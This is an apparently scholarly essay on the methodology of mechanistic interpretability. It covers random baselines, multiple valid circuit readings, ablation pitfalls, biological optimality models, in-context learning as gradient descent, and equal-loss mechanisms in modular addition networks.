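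The third experiment tested how well the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from representations in the 160-million-parameter Pythia. The embeddings of place names accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones. Because the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, this comparison isolates what the later layers add, and the 45% in the embeddings may itself be a product of training. A baseline has to randomise every part of the model that the claim is about, so a claim about the whole model would need a baseline with randomised embeddings too.

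### Many explanations can pass the same tests

A pattern that beats every random baseline can still have several incompatible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found that 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly.

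They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, requiring every neuron's activity to fit the gate they assigned to it. They found an average of 535.8 valid readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In one circuit from another XOR network, the same neuron could be read as a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) or a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0), depending on the threshold the researcher chose to separate "on" from "off".

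These tests may be too easy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want an explanation to match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. Méloux and colleagues also tried a test of this kind, using two algorithms for XOR. For each algorithm, they chose neurons that might carry its intermediate results and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity from a run on a different input. If the algorithm is placed correctly, the output should change exactly as it predicts. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

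The median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the count, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had more than one valid explanation.

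These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model, and a model that has to do thousands of things at once may allow fewer alternative readings. But nobody has shown that the problem goes away at scale, and if a neuron can be read as either NAND or NOR, the two readings disagree about what the network is doing. This ambiguity arises within a single set of weights, so it is separate from the question of whether different weights would reach the same loss. When a paper reports that its circuit reproduces a behaviour, it is natural to ask how many other circuits the researchers tried.

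### How ablation misleads

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example small enough to check by hand. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If X is 0 and 1 equally often, interventions have these effects:

| Intervention | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|
| Set A to 0 | 0% |
| Set B to 0 | 0% |
| Set both to 0 | 50% |
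| Give A the value it has on a randomly chosen input | 25% |

Ablating one unit at a time suggests that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit that works doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small. The last row does reveal A's influence, because the output is wrong when X is 0 and A receives a 1 from another input.

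In real networks, researchers call this sort of compensation self-repair, or the hydra effect. Ahmad and colleagues measured it in the braking neuron they found in Gemma 2, whose contribution to the correct verdict swung by as much as 6 nats when they reversed the main neurons' signal. Plain ablation is a milder intervention and should cause a smaller swing. A brake that eases off when there is less to hold back can be explained without supposing that networks evolve backups in case of damage. Ordinary training doesn't damage a network's neurons, unless the developers use dropout, which switches off random units.

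One remedy is to ablate the component while holding everything downstream at its original activity. Suppose a head contributes 1 nat, and later heads compensate for 0.7 nats when it is removed. Ordinary ablation shows a loss of 0.3 nats, which is what the network loses without the head. Ablation with the later heads frozen shows the full 1 nat that the head contributes directly when the network is intact.

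The replacement value matters too. Imagine that the French neuron's activity is about 4 on English text and 6 on French, and that later layers have adjusted to a level of around 4. The usual choices then measure different things:

- **Zero** removes the difference between the languages and also the constant 4. The loss on English text may rise because the later layers are receiving a level they never saw in training, even though the neuron tells them nothing about English.
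- **The mean** over all text is about 4.02 if 1% of it is French. This leaves English almost untouched and removes the signal on French. But a mean can be a value that never occurs: a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 may average 5.
- **Resampling** uses the neuron's activity on another passage, so each value is realistic on its own. The combination may not be, since the neuron now indicates English while its neighbours still indicate French.

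For a claim about detecting French, the mean or a resampled English value is a better replacement than zero, because the claim is about the difference between 4 and 6. If replacing the neuron's activation with zero does a lot of damage and replacing it with the mean does very little, the network probably depends on the neuron's usual level and makes little use of what it detects.

Ablating a component can also damage a network because other components have adapted to its presence, even if it no longer serves its original function. BERT has attention heads that link words by their grammatical relations, such as a verb to its subject, and a 2019 study found that pruning these heads hurt the model more than pruning others. This seems to support the claim that the model uses them for grammar, but Saphra suggests another explanation in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. The heads may have mattered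 early in training and later been replaced by something more complex, by which time other components had formed around them. Some components might then produce noise that others cancel. If one head adds 3 to a signal and another subtracts 3, ablating either one disturbs the network, but ablating both does not.

Across 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, how closely the attention heads followed grammar did not correlate significantly with either the model's loss or its score on a grammar test. Saphra treats this result cautiously because the models may have differed too little for an effect to show, and she relies more on experiments that change the training itself.

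Ablating components in pairs helps separate these cases. If removing both does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, each was probably compensating for the loss of the other. If removing both does less damage than removing either one, they were probably cancelling each other's effects. When one component simply feeds the other, removing both does about as much damage as removing one.

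### What a report should include

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state the scope of a claim, its uncertainty, the baselines they tested it against and the alternatives still open. For a claim that a component currently reduces the loss, a reader should expect at least the following:

- **Selection:** how many components the researchers screened, and whether they tested the winner on new data.
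- **Predictions:** which inputs the component should act on, how much ablation should change and what it should leave alone, all written down before the test.
- **Effect on the loss:** the change on data like the training data, with an error range, broken down by type of input and weighted by how common each type is.
- **Replacement values:** results for at least two, with an explanation if they disagree.
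- **Baselines:** the same analysis on randomised networks, and the same ablation on random components of similar activity.
- **Compensation:** what happens when likely backups are ablated as well, or when later components are held fixed.
- **Rivals:** which other circuits or readings passed the same tests, or an admission that nobody looked.

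## Deriving the best solution and checking whether training reaches it

To find out whether a trait is efficient, biologists often start with an optimality model, which specifies the animal's options, a currency for measuring success, and the constraints on what is possible. They derive the option that scores best and then compare it with what the animal does.

For example, a male dung fly that mates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less, and he could spend that time finding another female. The options are the possible mating times, t, and the currency is eggs fertilised per minute. The constraints are the time s he needs to find each female and the rate c at which he transfers sperm, which makes his share of the eggs 1 − e^(−ct). The best mating time maximises

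(1 − e^(−ct)) / (t + s)

and calculus gives the condition e^(ct) = 1 + c(t + s). If c is 0.06 per minute and s is 100 minutes, he should mate for about 37 minutes, which fertilises 89% of the eggs.

Those inputs are invented to resemble real flies, so the result is not evidence for the model. Charnov and Parker, in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, report that larger males transfer sperm faster and mate more briefly. As a result, ct stays near 2.2, and the last male to mate fertilises about 89% of the eggs whatever his size. This simple model also makes a prediction that could more easily prove wrong. By the condition above, ct can stay constant only if cs does too, so a male that transfers sperm twice as fast should also find his next female in half the time.

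For a neural network, the options are the computations its weights could carry out, and the currency is the average loss on the training data plus any weight decay penalty. The constraints include the architecture and the information in the input.

### Testing whether selection is enough

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, distinguish three claims that a biologist might make about a trait:

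- Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- Natural selection was an important cause.
- Natural selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is the best of the available variants.

Only the third claim implies that the trait is optimal. To test it, they use what they call a censored model, which leaves out every evolutionary force except selection. If the model's predictions fit the data to within sampling error, adding drift, mutation or genetic constraints could not improve the fit much, and selection is enough to explain the trait.

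The fit between the predicted and observed solutions has to be measured numerically. A model might correctly predict that a wasp will produce more daughters than sons, which would suggest that selection favored a bias toward daughters, but the actual ratio could still be far from the best one. Judging the fit by eye doesn't work. Orzack and Sober found that two biologists had described a sex ratio model as having "incredible precision", while a third saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

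The second part of their test compares individuals, because an average can hide differences between them. A female digger wasp can dig her own nest or enter another female's. In New Hampshire, the mix of the two behaviours didn't differ significantly from the predicted mix, and neither did individual females differ significantly from each other. Orzack and Sober accept this as evidence of optimal behaviour, although the model failed for a population in Michigan. In the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, most of the 12 strains tested changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but the ratios didn't match the predicted values and the strains differed from each other. Selection was probably important there, but the data don't support optimality. After looking at hundreds of studies, Orzack and Sober found only these two data sets that could be used to distinguish the second claim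 from the third.

For networks, the obvious counterpart of an individual is a training run from a different seed. Suppose the best answer to some question is 0.667, five networks answer 0.600, and another five answer 0.734. Their average is exactly right, but none of them is optimal. Someone who trained only two networks might easily miss this.

The usual objection to optimality models is that a researcher can always rescue a failed one by adding a constraint. Orzack and Sober would accept the revised model only if the new constraint has independent justification and the model then fits all individuals equally well. They add, much as Kim does, that non-adaptive stories are just as easy to invent.

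Some behavioural ecologists respond that their models "do not test the proposition that animals are optimal". This is methodological adaptationism in Godfrey-Smith's sense. Anyone who assumes optimality to learn from a model's failures can't also count its successes as evidence that the animals are optimal.

### The best guess about a coin

Suppose we train a network on tosses of many coins. Each coin has its own probability of heads, θ, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The network receives a few tosses of one coin and must output the probability that the next toss will be heads.

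A coin with bias θ produces three heads and a tail, in a given order, with probability θ³(1 − θ). The best prediction is the average of θ, weighted by that probability:

∫θ⁴(1 − θ)dθ / ∫θ³(1 − θ)dθ = (1/30) / (1/20) = 2/3

After h heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives (h + 1)/(n + 2). The raw frequency, 0.75, is too confident because four tosses can easily be lopsided by luck. Predicting 0.667 gives an expected loss of 0.637 nats, and predicting 0.75 gives 0.654, about 0.017 nats more. If predictions were scored by the number of correct guesses, both would count as guessing heads and would score the same.

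If networks from many seeds all answer 0.667, we have good evidence that they reach the best answer for this sequence. We still don't know how they do it. A network could count heads and tails, or it could keep track of how plausible each possible bias is. It could also have memorised the answers, since sequences of up to four tosses contain only 15 combinations of heads and tails. Or it might use a cruder rule, such as moving the raw frequency a third of the way towards 0.5. That rule also gives 0.667 after three heads in four tosses, but it fails elsewhere:

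| Tosses seen | Best prediction | One-third rule | Raw frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 3 heads in 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 15 heads in 20 | 0.727 | 0.667 | 0.75 |

Testing other sequences would rule out the one-third rule, but it could not show whether the network counts or tracks the possible biases, because both methods give the best answer every time. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the network and intervene on it.

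The coin example also shows how easily someone can defend a claim that a network is optimal by changing the assumptions about its environment. Suppose the network answers 0.75. Someone could claim that this is the best answer for a world in which nearly every coin almost always lands the same way up, and they would be mathematically correct. We can dismiss the claim because we chose the coins. Nobody knows the corresponding facts about all the text used to train a language model, so a similar defense would be much harder to rule out.

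### Fitting a line from examples in the prompt

A language model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and researchers study a simplified version of it. Each prompt contains n examples, and each example has a list of d numbers, x, and an answer, y = w·x. The hidden coefficients w are different in every prompt, and the network has to give the answer for a new x.

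One way to do this is to solve for w exactly. Another is to start with w = 0 and improve it by gradient descent, which would happen inside the network while it reads the prompt and is separate from the gradient descent that trained it. After one step of size η, the prediction for the new input x′ is:

(η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x′)

Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that makes attention weights add up to one, can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new input with each example, multiplies each example's answer by the similarity, and adds up the results. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) had already proved that a transformer can compute a gradient step, but the proof doesn't show that training will find the necessary parameters.

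von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, checked this by training a single linear attention layer, mostly on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, the trained weights also matched a set that the team had worked out by hand, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. When the team tested inputs from a wider range than in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. This is particularly good evidence about the mechanism, because the training loss doesn't depend on those inputs and so gave the two no reason to agree there.

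Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derived the best solution for one linear layer. If the inputs follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, it is a single gradient step of size n/(n + d + 1). For ten examples of ten numbers, that is 10/21, or about 0.48. The expected squared error is d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1), which is about 5.2, compared with 10 for a network that always answers zero. Solving for w exactly would bring the error to zero, because there are ten equations for ten unknowns. The optimal layer leaves more than half of the error, and the derivation explains why a one-layer network uses such a poor method.

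If the inputs vary more in some directions than others, the best layer also rescales the gradient separately in each direction, which is called preconditioning. With ten examples and two directions whose variances are 1 and 0.01, the formula multiplies the gradient by 0.83 in the first direction and 8.9 in the second. Fully correcting for the difference in variance would mean multiplying by 1 and 100, but ten examples are too few to do that safely. Plain gradient descent uses the same multiplier in both directions, so its predictions differ from the best layer's.

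An optimum may exist without training reaching it. Ahn and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that training does reach it for a single layer. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also finds that one gradient step is the optimum for a single linear layer.

The match is less exact for deeper networks. von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several layers generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A much better fit came from a variant they call GD++, which also shrinks the inputs at each layer, most strongly in the directions where they vary most. With a typical setting, variances of 1 and 0.1 become 0.36 and 0.092. The ratio falls from 10 to about 4, so the next gradient step can make progress in both directions at once. But the team had to tune ten additional parameters to match a five-layer network,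 and averaging the trained and hand-built weights now raised the loss.

GD++ could be a rescue of the kind Orzack and Sober warned about, since the team turned to it when plain gradient descent didn't fit. Ahn and colleagues give GD++ some independent support. In their analysis of deeper networks, it corresponds to a critical point of the loss, where small changes to the weights have no first-order effect. They did not prove that this is the lowest point, although the loss there was close to zero in their three-layer experiments.

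*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, based on the curvature of the error as well as its gradient, rather than gradient descent. In a simple case, each step of gradient descent halves the error, while each step of Newton's method, which is second-order, squares it. Starting from an error of 0.5, both reach 0.25 after one step, but after four steps gradient descent has reached 0.03 and Newton's method 0.00002. Because the two methods match after one step, one-layer networks can't settle which one transformers use, and deeper networks are the best place to look.

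*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) gives another reason depth matters: if each layer performs one gradient step, the number of layers needed grows with the condition number, which measures how unevenly the inputs vary. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), gradient descent needs four steps to match a transformer built around the exact formula, and that transformer seems too small to carry out four steps by the known method. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) changes the constraint by training the network to work out w itself over several written steps.

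These results don't show that ordinary language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. When von Oswald and colleagues presented each x and y as separate tokens, as a language model would receive them, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step and took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer seemed to be used for joining each x to its y, which resembles the copying that induction heads do. Their networks with softmax attention also matched gradient descent less closely than those with linear attention.

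### Keeping track of a hidden state

In the coin problem, the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Now suppose there are two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, with a 10% chance of switching between them before each new toss. If we start with no idea which coin is in use, seeing heads raises the probability that it's the first coin to 0.9, and the possible switch lowers it to 0.82. If we then see tails, the probability falls to 0.37 after allowing for another possible switch. If we had seen tails and then heads, it would be 0.63. The best predictor has to keep updating this probability, and a network that only counted heads would treat both sequences alike.

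When there are three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that different sequences lead to can form a fractal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated such a pattern and looked for it in a transformer trained only to predict the next token. They fitted a linear map from the network's activity to the calculated beliefs. The fractal was visible in the trained network's activity and had emerged gradually during training.

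Shai and colleagues tested whether the network represents only the probabilities of the next token. They used a process that repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third that depends on both. Some sequences lead to the same prediction for the next bit but different beliefs about later ones. The network's activity distinguished these beliefs, although the information was spread over several layers. This is a better test than the fractal alone, because a network that represented only next-token probabilities would not distinguish them. As with the French neuron, though, only an intervention can show whether the network uses the information.

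*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined how the network computes its beliefs. The textbook method updates the belief one token at a time, but attention handles the earlier tokens in parallel, so a single layer cannot simply follow that method. The team modified the equations for the best predictor to allow for this. The revised equations predicted the attention patterns and the geometry in one-layer networks, and later layers in deeper networks refined the result. The added constraint is justified because it comes from the design of attention, which is known in advance, and did not have to be inferred from the network's failure to match the original prediction.

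### When the loss alone predicts the wrong strategy

A training set contains a limited number of tasks, and this can change the best strategy. Suppose it contains only two coins, with biases of 0.25 and 0.75. After three heads in four tosses, there is a 0.9 probability that the coin is the one with bias 0.75, so the best prediction for the next toss is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. A network that memorised the two coins would give this answer. One that allowed for every possible bias would answer 0.667 and have a slightly higher training loss.

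When a training set contains many tasks, transformers often learn the general strategy first and shift towards memorising only later, although they should always memorise if only the loss mattered. To account for this, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models the network's predictions as a weighted average of the two strategies, with a penalty for complexity. Longer training shifts the weight towards the strategy with the lower loss, while the penalty favours the simpler one. The paper reports that this model "almost perfectly predicts" the transformers' outputs throughout training.

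The team fitted some of the model's parameters to the results, so the close fit is less impressive than a correct prediction made in advance would be. The model also predicts that the time before the switch to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that it did. A simplified calculation shows why, using coins as the tasks. Suppose memorising each coin adds a complexity penalty of 10 nats, and memorising all 100 coins in a training set reduces the loss by 0.002 nats per sequence. It then takes 1,000/0.002 = 500,000 sequences for the total reduction to equal the penalty. With 200 coins, the penalty doubles, and the reduction per sequence shrinks because more coins come closer to covering every possible bias. If the reduction halves, the switch takes 2 million sequences, which is four times as long for twice as many coins.

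This makes the complexity cost more than an ad hoc fix for a failed model, but it doesn't show that the networks are optimal in the original sense, because the cost isn't part of the training loss. The cost may instead describe which strategies gradient descent finds first, in which case the loss alone doesn't explain the strategy.

### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in rats and other mammals that fire when the animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced points, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In 2018, two research groups reported that networks trained to track their position from their own movements developed similar units, although they weren't explicitly trained to do so. One possible explanation is that grid cells are the best way to track position, and that brains have them for the same reason.

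Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend this way of reasoning, which they call a kind of methodological adaptationism. Their main support comes from vision, where networks trained to classify images predicted activity in several visual areas of monkeys' brains without being trained on brain recordings. Untrained and shallower networks did worse. Cao and Yamins argue that difficult tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so two systems that succeed at the same difficult task probably work in similar ways. They accept that the argument fails when a task has many solutions, because which one appears then depends on history.

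Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had already offered a mathematical explanation of the networks' grid cells in 2019. Their networks were trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each active around one location. If a ring of inhibition surrounds each active spot, patterns with one particular spacing are the most useful for reproducing these targets. Stripes, squares and hexagons with that spacing can do equally well, but hexagons do best if the network's units cannot have negative activity.

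Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained thousands of networks with different architectures and settings. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended on the researchers' choices, especially the shape of the simulated place cells. The spacing of the grid also depended on the width chosen for those cells, and the networks did not produce the several distinct spacings found in real brains. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that researchers had largely built the grid cells into the networks through such choices.

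Sorscher and colleagues replied later that year in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators*. They argued that hexagonal grid cells had appeared when their theory's conditions were met and not otherwise, so the failures supported the theory. They also considered these conditions mild. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the theory only sometimes predicted well what the trained networks did, and that the important conditions had nothing to do with tracking position.

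Sorscher and colleagues are right that a theory can gain support from correctly predicting when a structure will be absent. But the theory they defend covers only networks that reproduce a certain kind of target using units whose activity cannot be negative. The claim that attracted attention was that grid cells are the best way to track position, and the networks that tracked position well without them are strong evidence against it. Grid cells might still be optimal for a different goal. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks with another objective and obtained grids with several spacings.

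### Choosing the model before looking

The grid-cell researchers could have avoided some of this argument by stating at the start which parts of the set-up belonged to the task and which they had chosen. Anyone claiming that a component is optimal should fix the quantity being optimized and the constraints before looking for the component. This also applies to derivations about superposition, since the best arrangement can depend on how often features occur or how much each one matters to the loss.

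The model should then make a numerical prediction that a plausible rival does not share, as the best rule for the coin does after twenty tosses. For the grid cells, the most informative experiment is to change the place-cell targets while still requiring the network to track its position. If the grids disappear but tracking remains accurate, the need to track position cannot have produced them.

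## When many solutions have the same loss

An optimality model works best when one solution beats all the others, but in a neural network many different settings of the weights usually give the same loss. If two runs reach the same loss with different mechanisms, the loss can't explain why each run got its particular mechanism. The explanation has to come from the starting weights, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the architecture or chance.

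### Two weights and one target

Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and must turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. The loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 has zero loss, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1).

If training takes very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

dw₁/dt = −(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂

dw₂/dt = −(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁

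Multiplying the first equation by 2w₁ and the second by 2w₂ makes their right-hand sides identical. So w₁² and w₂² change by the same amount, and w₁² − w₂² keeps its starting value throughout training. That difference and the condition w₁w₂ = 1 determine where the run ends.

| Start | Training | End | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Tiny steps | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| (0.1, 0) | Tiny steps | (1.00, 1.00) | 2.00 |
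| (2, 0) | Steps of size 0.5 | (1.46, 0.68) | 2.61 |
| (2, 0) | Tiny steps, weight decay of 0.01 | (0.99, 0.99) | 1.98 |

The first two runs differ only in where they start. Both reach the same product because of the loss, but they split it differently between the factors because of their starting points. The loss supplied the gradient at every step, but both runs descended the same loss surface, so the loss alone can't explain why the splits differ.

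The third run starts where the first did but uses a larger step size. Each step slightly shrinks the difference between the squares, so the run ends at a more even split. In the fourth run, weight decay removes the difference altogether, but the loss ends at 0.00005 instead of zero. With weight decay, training in effect lowers the loss plus a penalty on large weights, and the solutions with zero loss do not all have the same total. Anyone who claims that two solutions are equally good should therefore say whether they are counting the penalty.

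### The same outputs from different internals

With more units, splitting a product differently can change the hidden activity enough to mislead a researcher. Take a network with two linear layers that must reproduce its input, which is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). One solution passes the inputs through the first layer unchanged, so their hidden activity vectors are at right angles. Another maps them to (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which point in almost the same direction, and the second layer separates them with weights as large as 10. The two networks give identical outputs for every possible input, but someone who compared the hidden activity would conclude that the second network barely distinguishes the two inputs.

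Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed this separation between function and internal structure in deep linear networks. They found that requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights removes much of the freedom. In the example, the second network tolerates noise less well, because an error of 0.01 in its hidden activity can move an output by as much as 0.1, compared with at most 0.01 in the first.

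Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) compared networks that draw the same image. People bred some of them by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, and the others were trained by gradient descent to copy those pictures. In the bred networks, changing a single weight could alter one meaningful part of the picture, such as a skull's mouth. The trained networks had much messier internals. The comparison covers only a few images, but it shows that one network can copy another's output perfectly without sharing its internal structure.

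### Adding on a circle

Researchers have studied equal-loss solutions most closely in modular addition, where a network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. If p is 59, then 40 + 30 gives 11.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers do this. The network places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. Trigonometric identities combine the two positions, and each candidate answer c gets a score:

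cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score is 1 when c is right and lower otherwise. The mechanism forms gradually after the network has memorised its training examples, and a clean-up phase then removes the memorised answers.

One frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer then scores barely higher than its neighbours. With p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.994. If the network adds up the scores for frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 1.94. The wider gap lowers the loss, so the loss favours several frequencies over one.

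The loss doesn't explain why a network would use frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in particular. Suppose we multiply every number in the problem by 2, modulo 59. The addition table stays the same apart from the labels, but the frequencies become 6, 34 and 29, so the two sets must do equally well over all possible sums. The loss can still rule out some sets, since frequencies 1, 2 and 3 together leave a gap of only 0.08. But every good set can be relabeled to give others that are equally good, so something other than the loss must determine which of them the network learns.

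In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated what determines which frequencies a network keeps when it learns addition modulo 59. There are 29 distinct frequencies. Random starting weights contain a little of each, and usually three to five survive training. The team took 10 sets of starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training data. Frequencies that were stronger at the start tended to survive more often, with a correlation of 0.85.

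They then made one frequency in the starting weights much stronger than the rest, and it survived training nearly every time. When they made it much weaker, it rarely survived. This is good evidence that the starting weights help to cause the outcome, but they don't fully determine it, because training sometimes revived frequencies that had begun near zero.

"Fittest" is misleading here because a frequency counts as fit in these experiments if it starts strong or grows quickly, and it can win without being any better for addition than the others. In Gould and Lewontin's terms, the result is closer to the *Cerion* shells than to the eye. Starting strength does affect how quickly a frequency becomes useful, though. Networks that began with only the two frequencies that would have ended up strongest learned the task well with those two, while networks that began with two random frequencies learned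 it less well and ended up with at least three.

Other factors determine how many frequencies survive. The number rises with embedding size and falls as weight decay gets stronger. Without weight decay, all frequencies survive and the network fails to generalise.

### The clock and the pizza

The networks can also differ in how they combine the two positions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention stayed constant. They concluded that the standard network used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, and named it the clock. This method requires multiplying the two inputs together, which attention can do.

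The network with constant attention used a method called the pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two positions. This midpoint falls inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that direction gives the answer, 4. The midpoint between 9 and 1 lies in the direction of 11, which doubles to 22, or 10 on the clock. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t.

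The pizza has a weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The scores should therefore shrink as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, this formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Using several circles lets the network handle pairs of numbers that a single circle handles poorly, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

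The team then trained many networks with attention set somewhere between constant and fully learned. Weak attention led to pizzas and strong attention to clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. All the networks in this comparison got every validation example right, so accuracy can't explain why some learned one method and some the other. Their losses may still have differed slightly, because loss is lower when a network is right by a wider margin, and that difference could have contributed.

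Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed the team's test for circular embeddings. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves. Some of these may be circles that the test missed. The test uses the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and Ding and colleagues found that these directions match the underlying circles only loosely.

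### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences are shallower than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all the variants as approximations to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and the sets for different frequencies overlap only at the right answer.

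A few frequencies are enough to pick out the right answer. By the paper's formula, when p is 59, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by a tenth of its own score. When p is 590, six are enough. The team also replaced neurons with fitted sine waves in networks of one to four layers, and the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings.

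Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the clock and pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded one of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' published networks and examined the layer just after attention. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions and formed the flat disc of a pizza. They also trained hundreds of new networks, and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure from those with learned attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

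That conclusion may be too strong. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the final scores depended on the distance between a and b, and the results for the two networks were very different. Networks could share a first layer and still differ in later layers.

The paper's exception is more informative. Each neuron in the first layer adds a wave in a to a wave in b. If the two waves always have the same phase, the layer can carry only the sum of the two positions, which gives a disc. If the phases are independent, the layer carries both positions, which gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. With the same learning rate and weight decay, a network that added the two embeddings before its first layer formed a disc, and one that placed them side by side formed a torus. The first network could only form a disc, because its neurons never receive a and b separately. Its wiring therefore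 explains the disc, even though the disc would appear with every random seed.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened torus and count both as one family. That is reasonable, but whether the networks have the same mechanism then depends on how much detail the description includes. The networks all use waves and circles, but they differ in which frequencies they use, how many, and whether they keep the inputs separate. An explanation in terms of the loss is most likely to work for the circles. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives them from the rules of addition. If a network's continuous representation respects a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), the numbers must lie along a closed loop.

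### Adding an objective to break the tie

A defender of adaptationist explanations can reply that solutions with the same loss still differ on a second objective. Training tends to reach some of these solutions and not others, and researchers can often write this tendency, called implicit bias, as an objective. Common candidates are small weights, a large margin between right and wrong answers, and flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

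In the two-weight network, the flattest solution is also the one with the smallest weights. The curvature of the loss at a perfect solution, in its steepest direction, is w₁² + w₂², which is smallest when the weights are equal. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the step size times this curvature is less than 2, so the optimizer can also rule out sharp solutions. With a step size of 0.5, the product at (2.06, 0.49) is 2.24, so training can't stay there.

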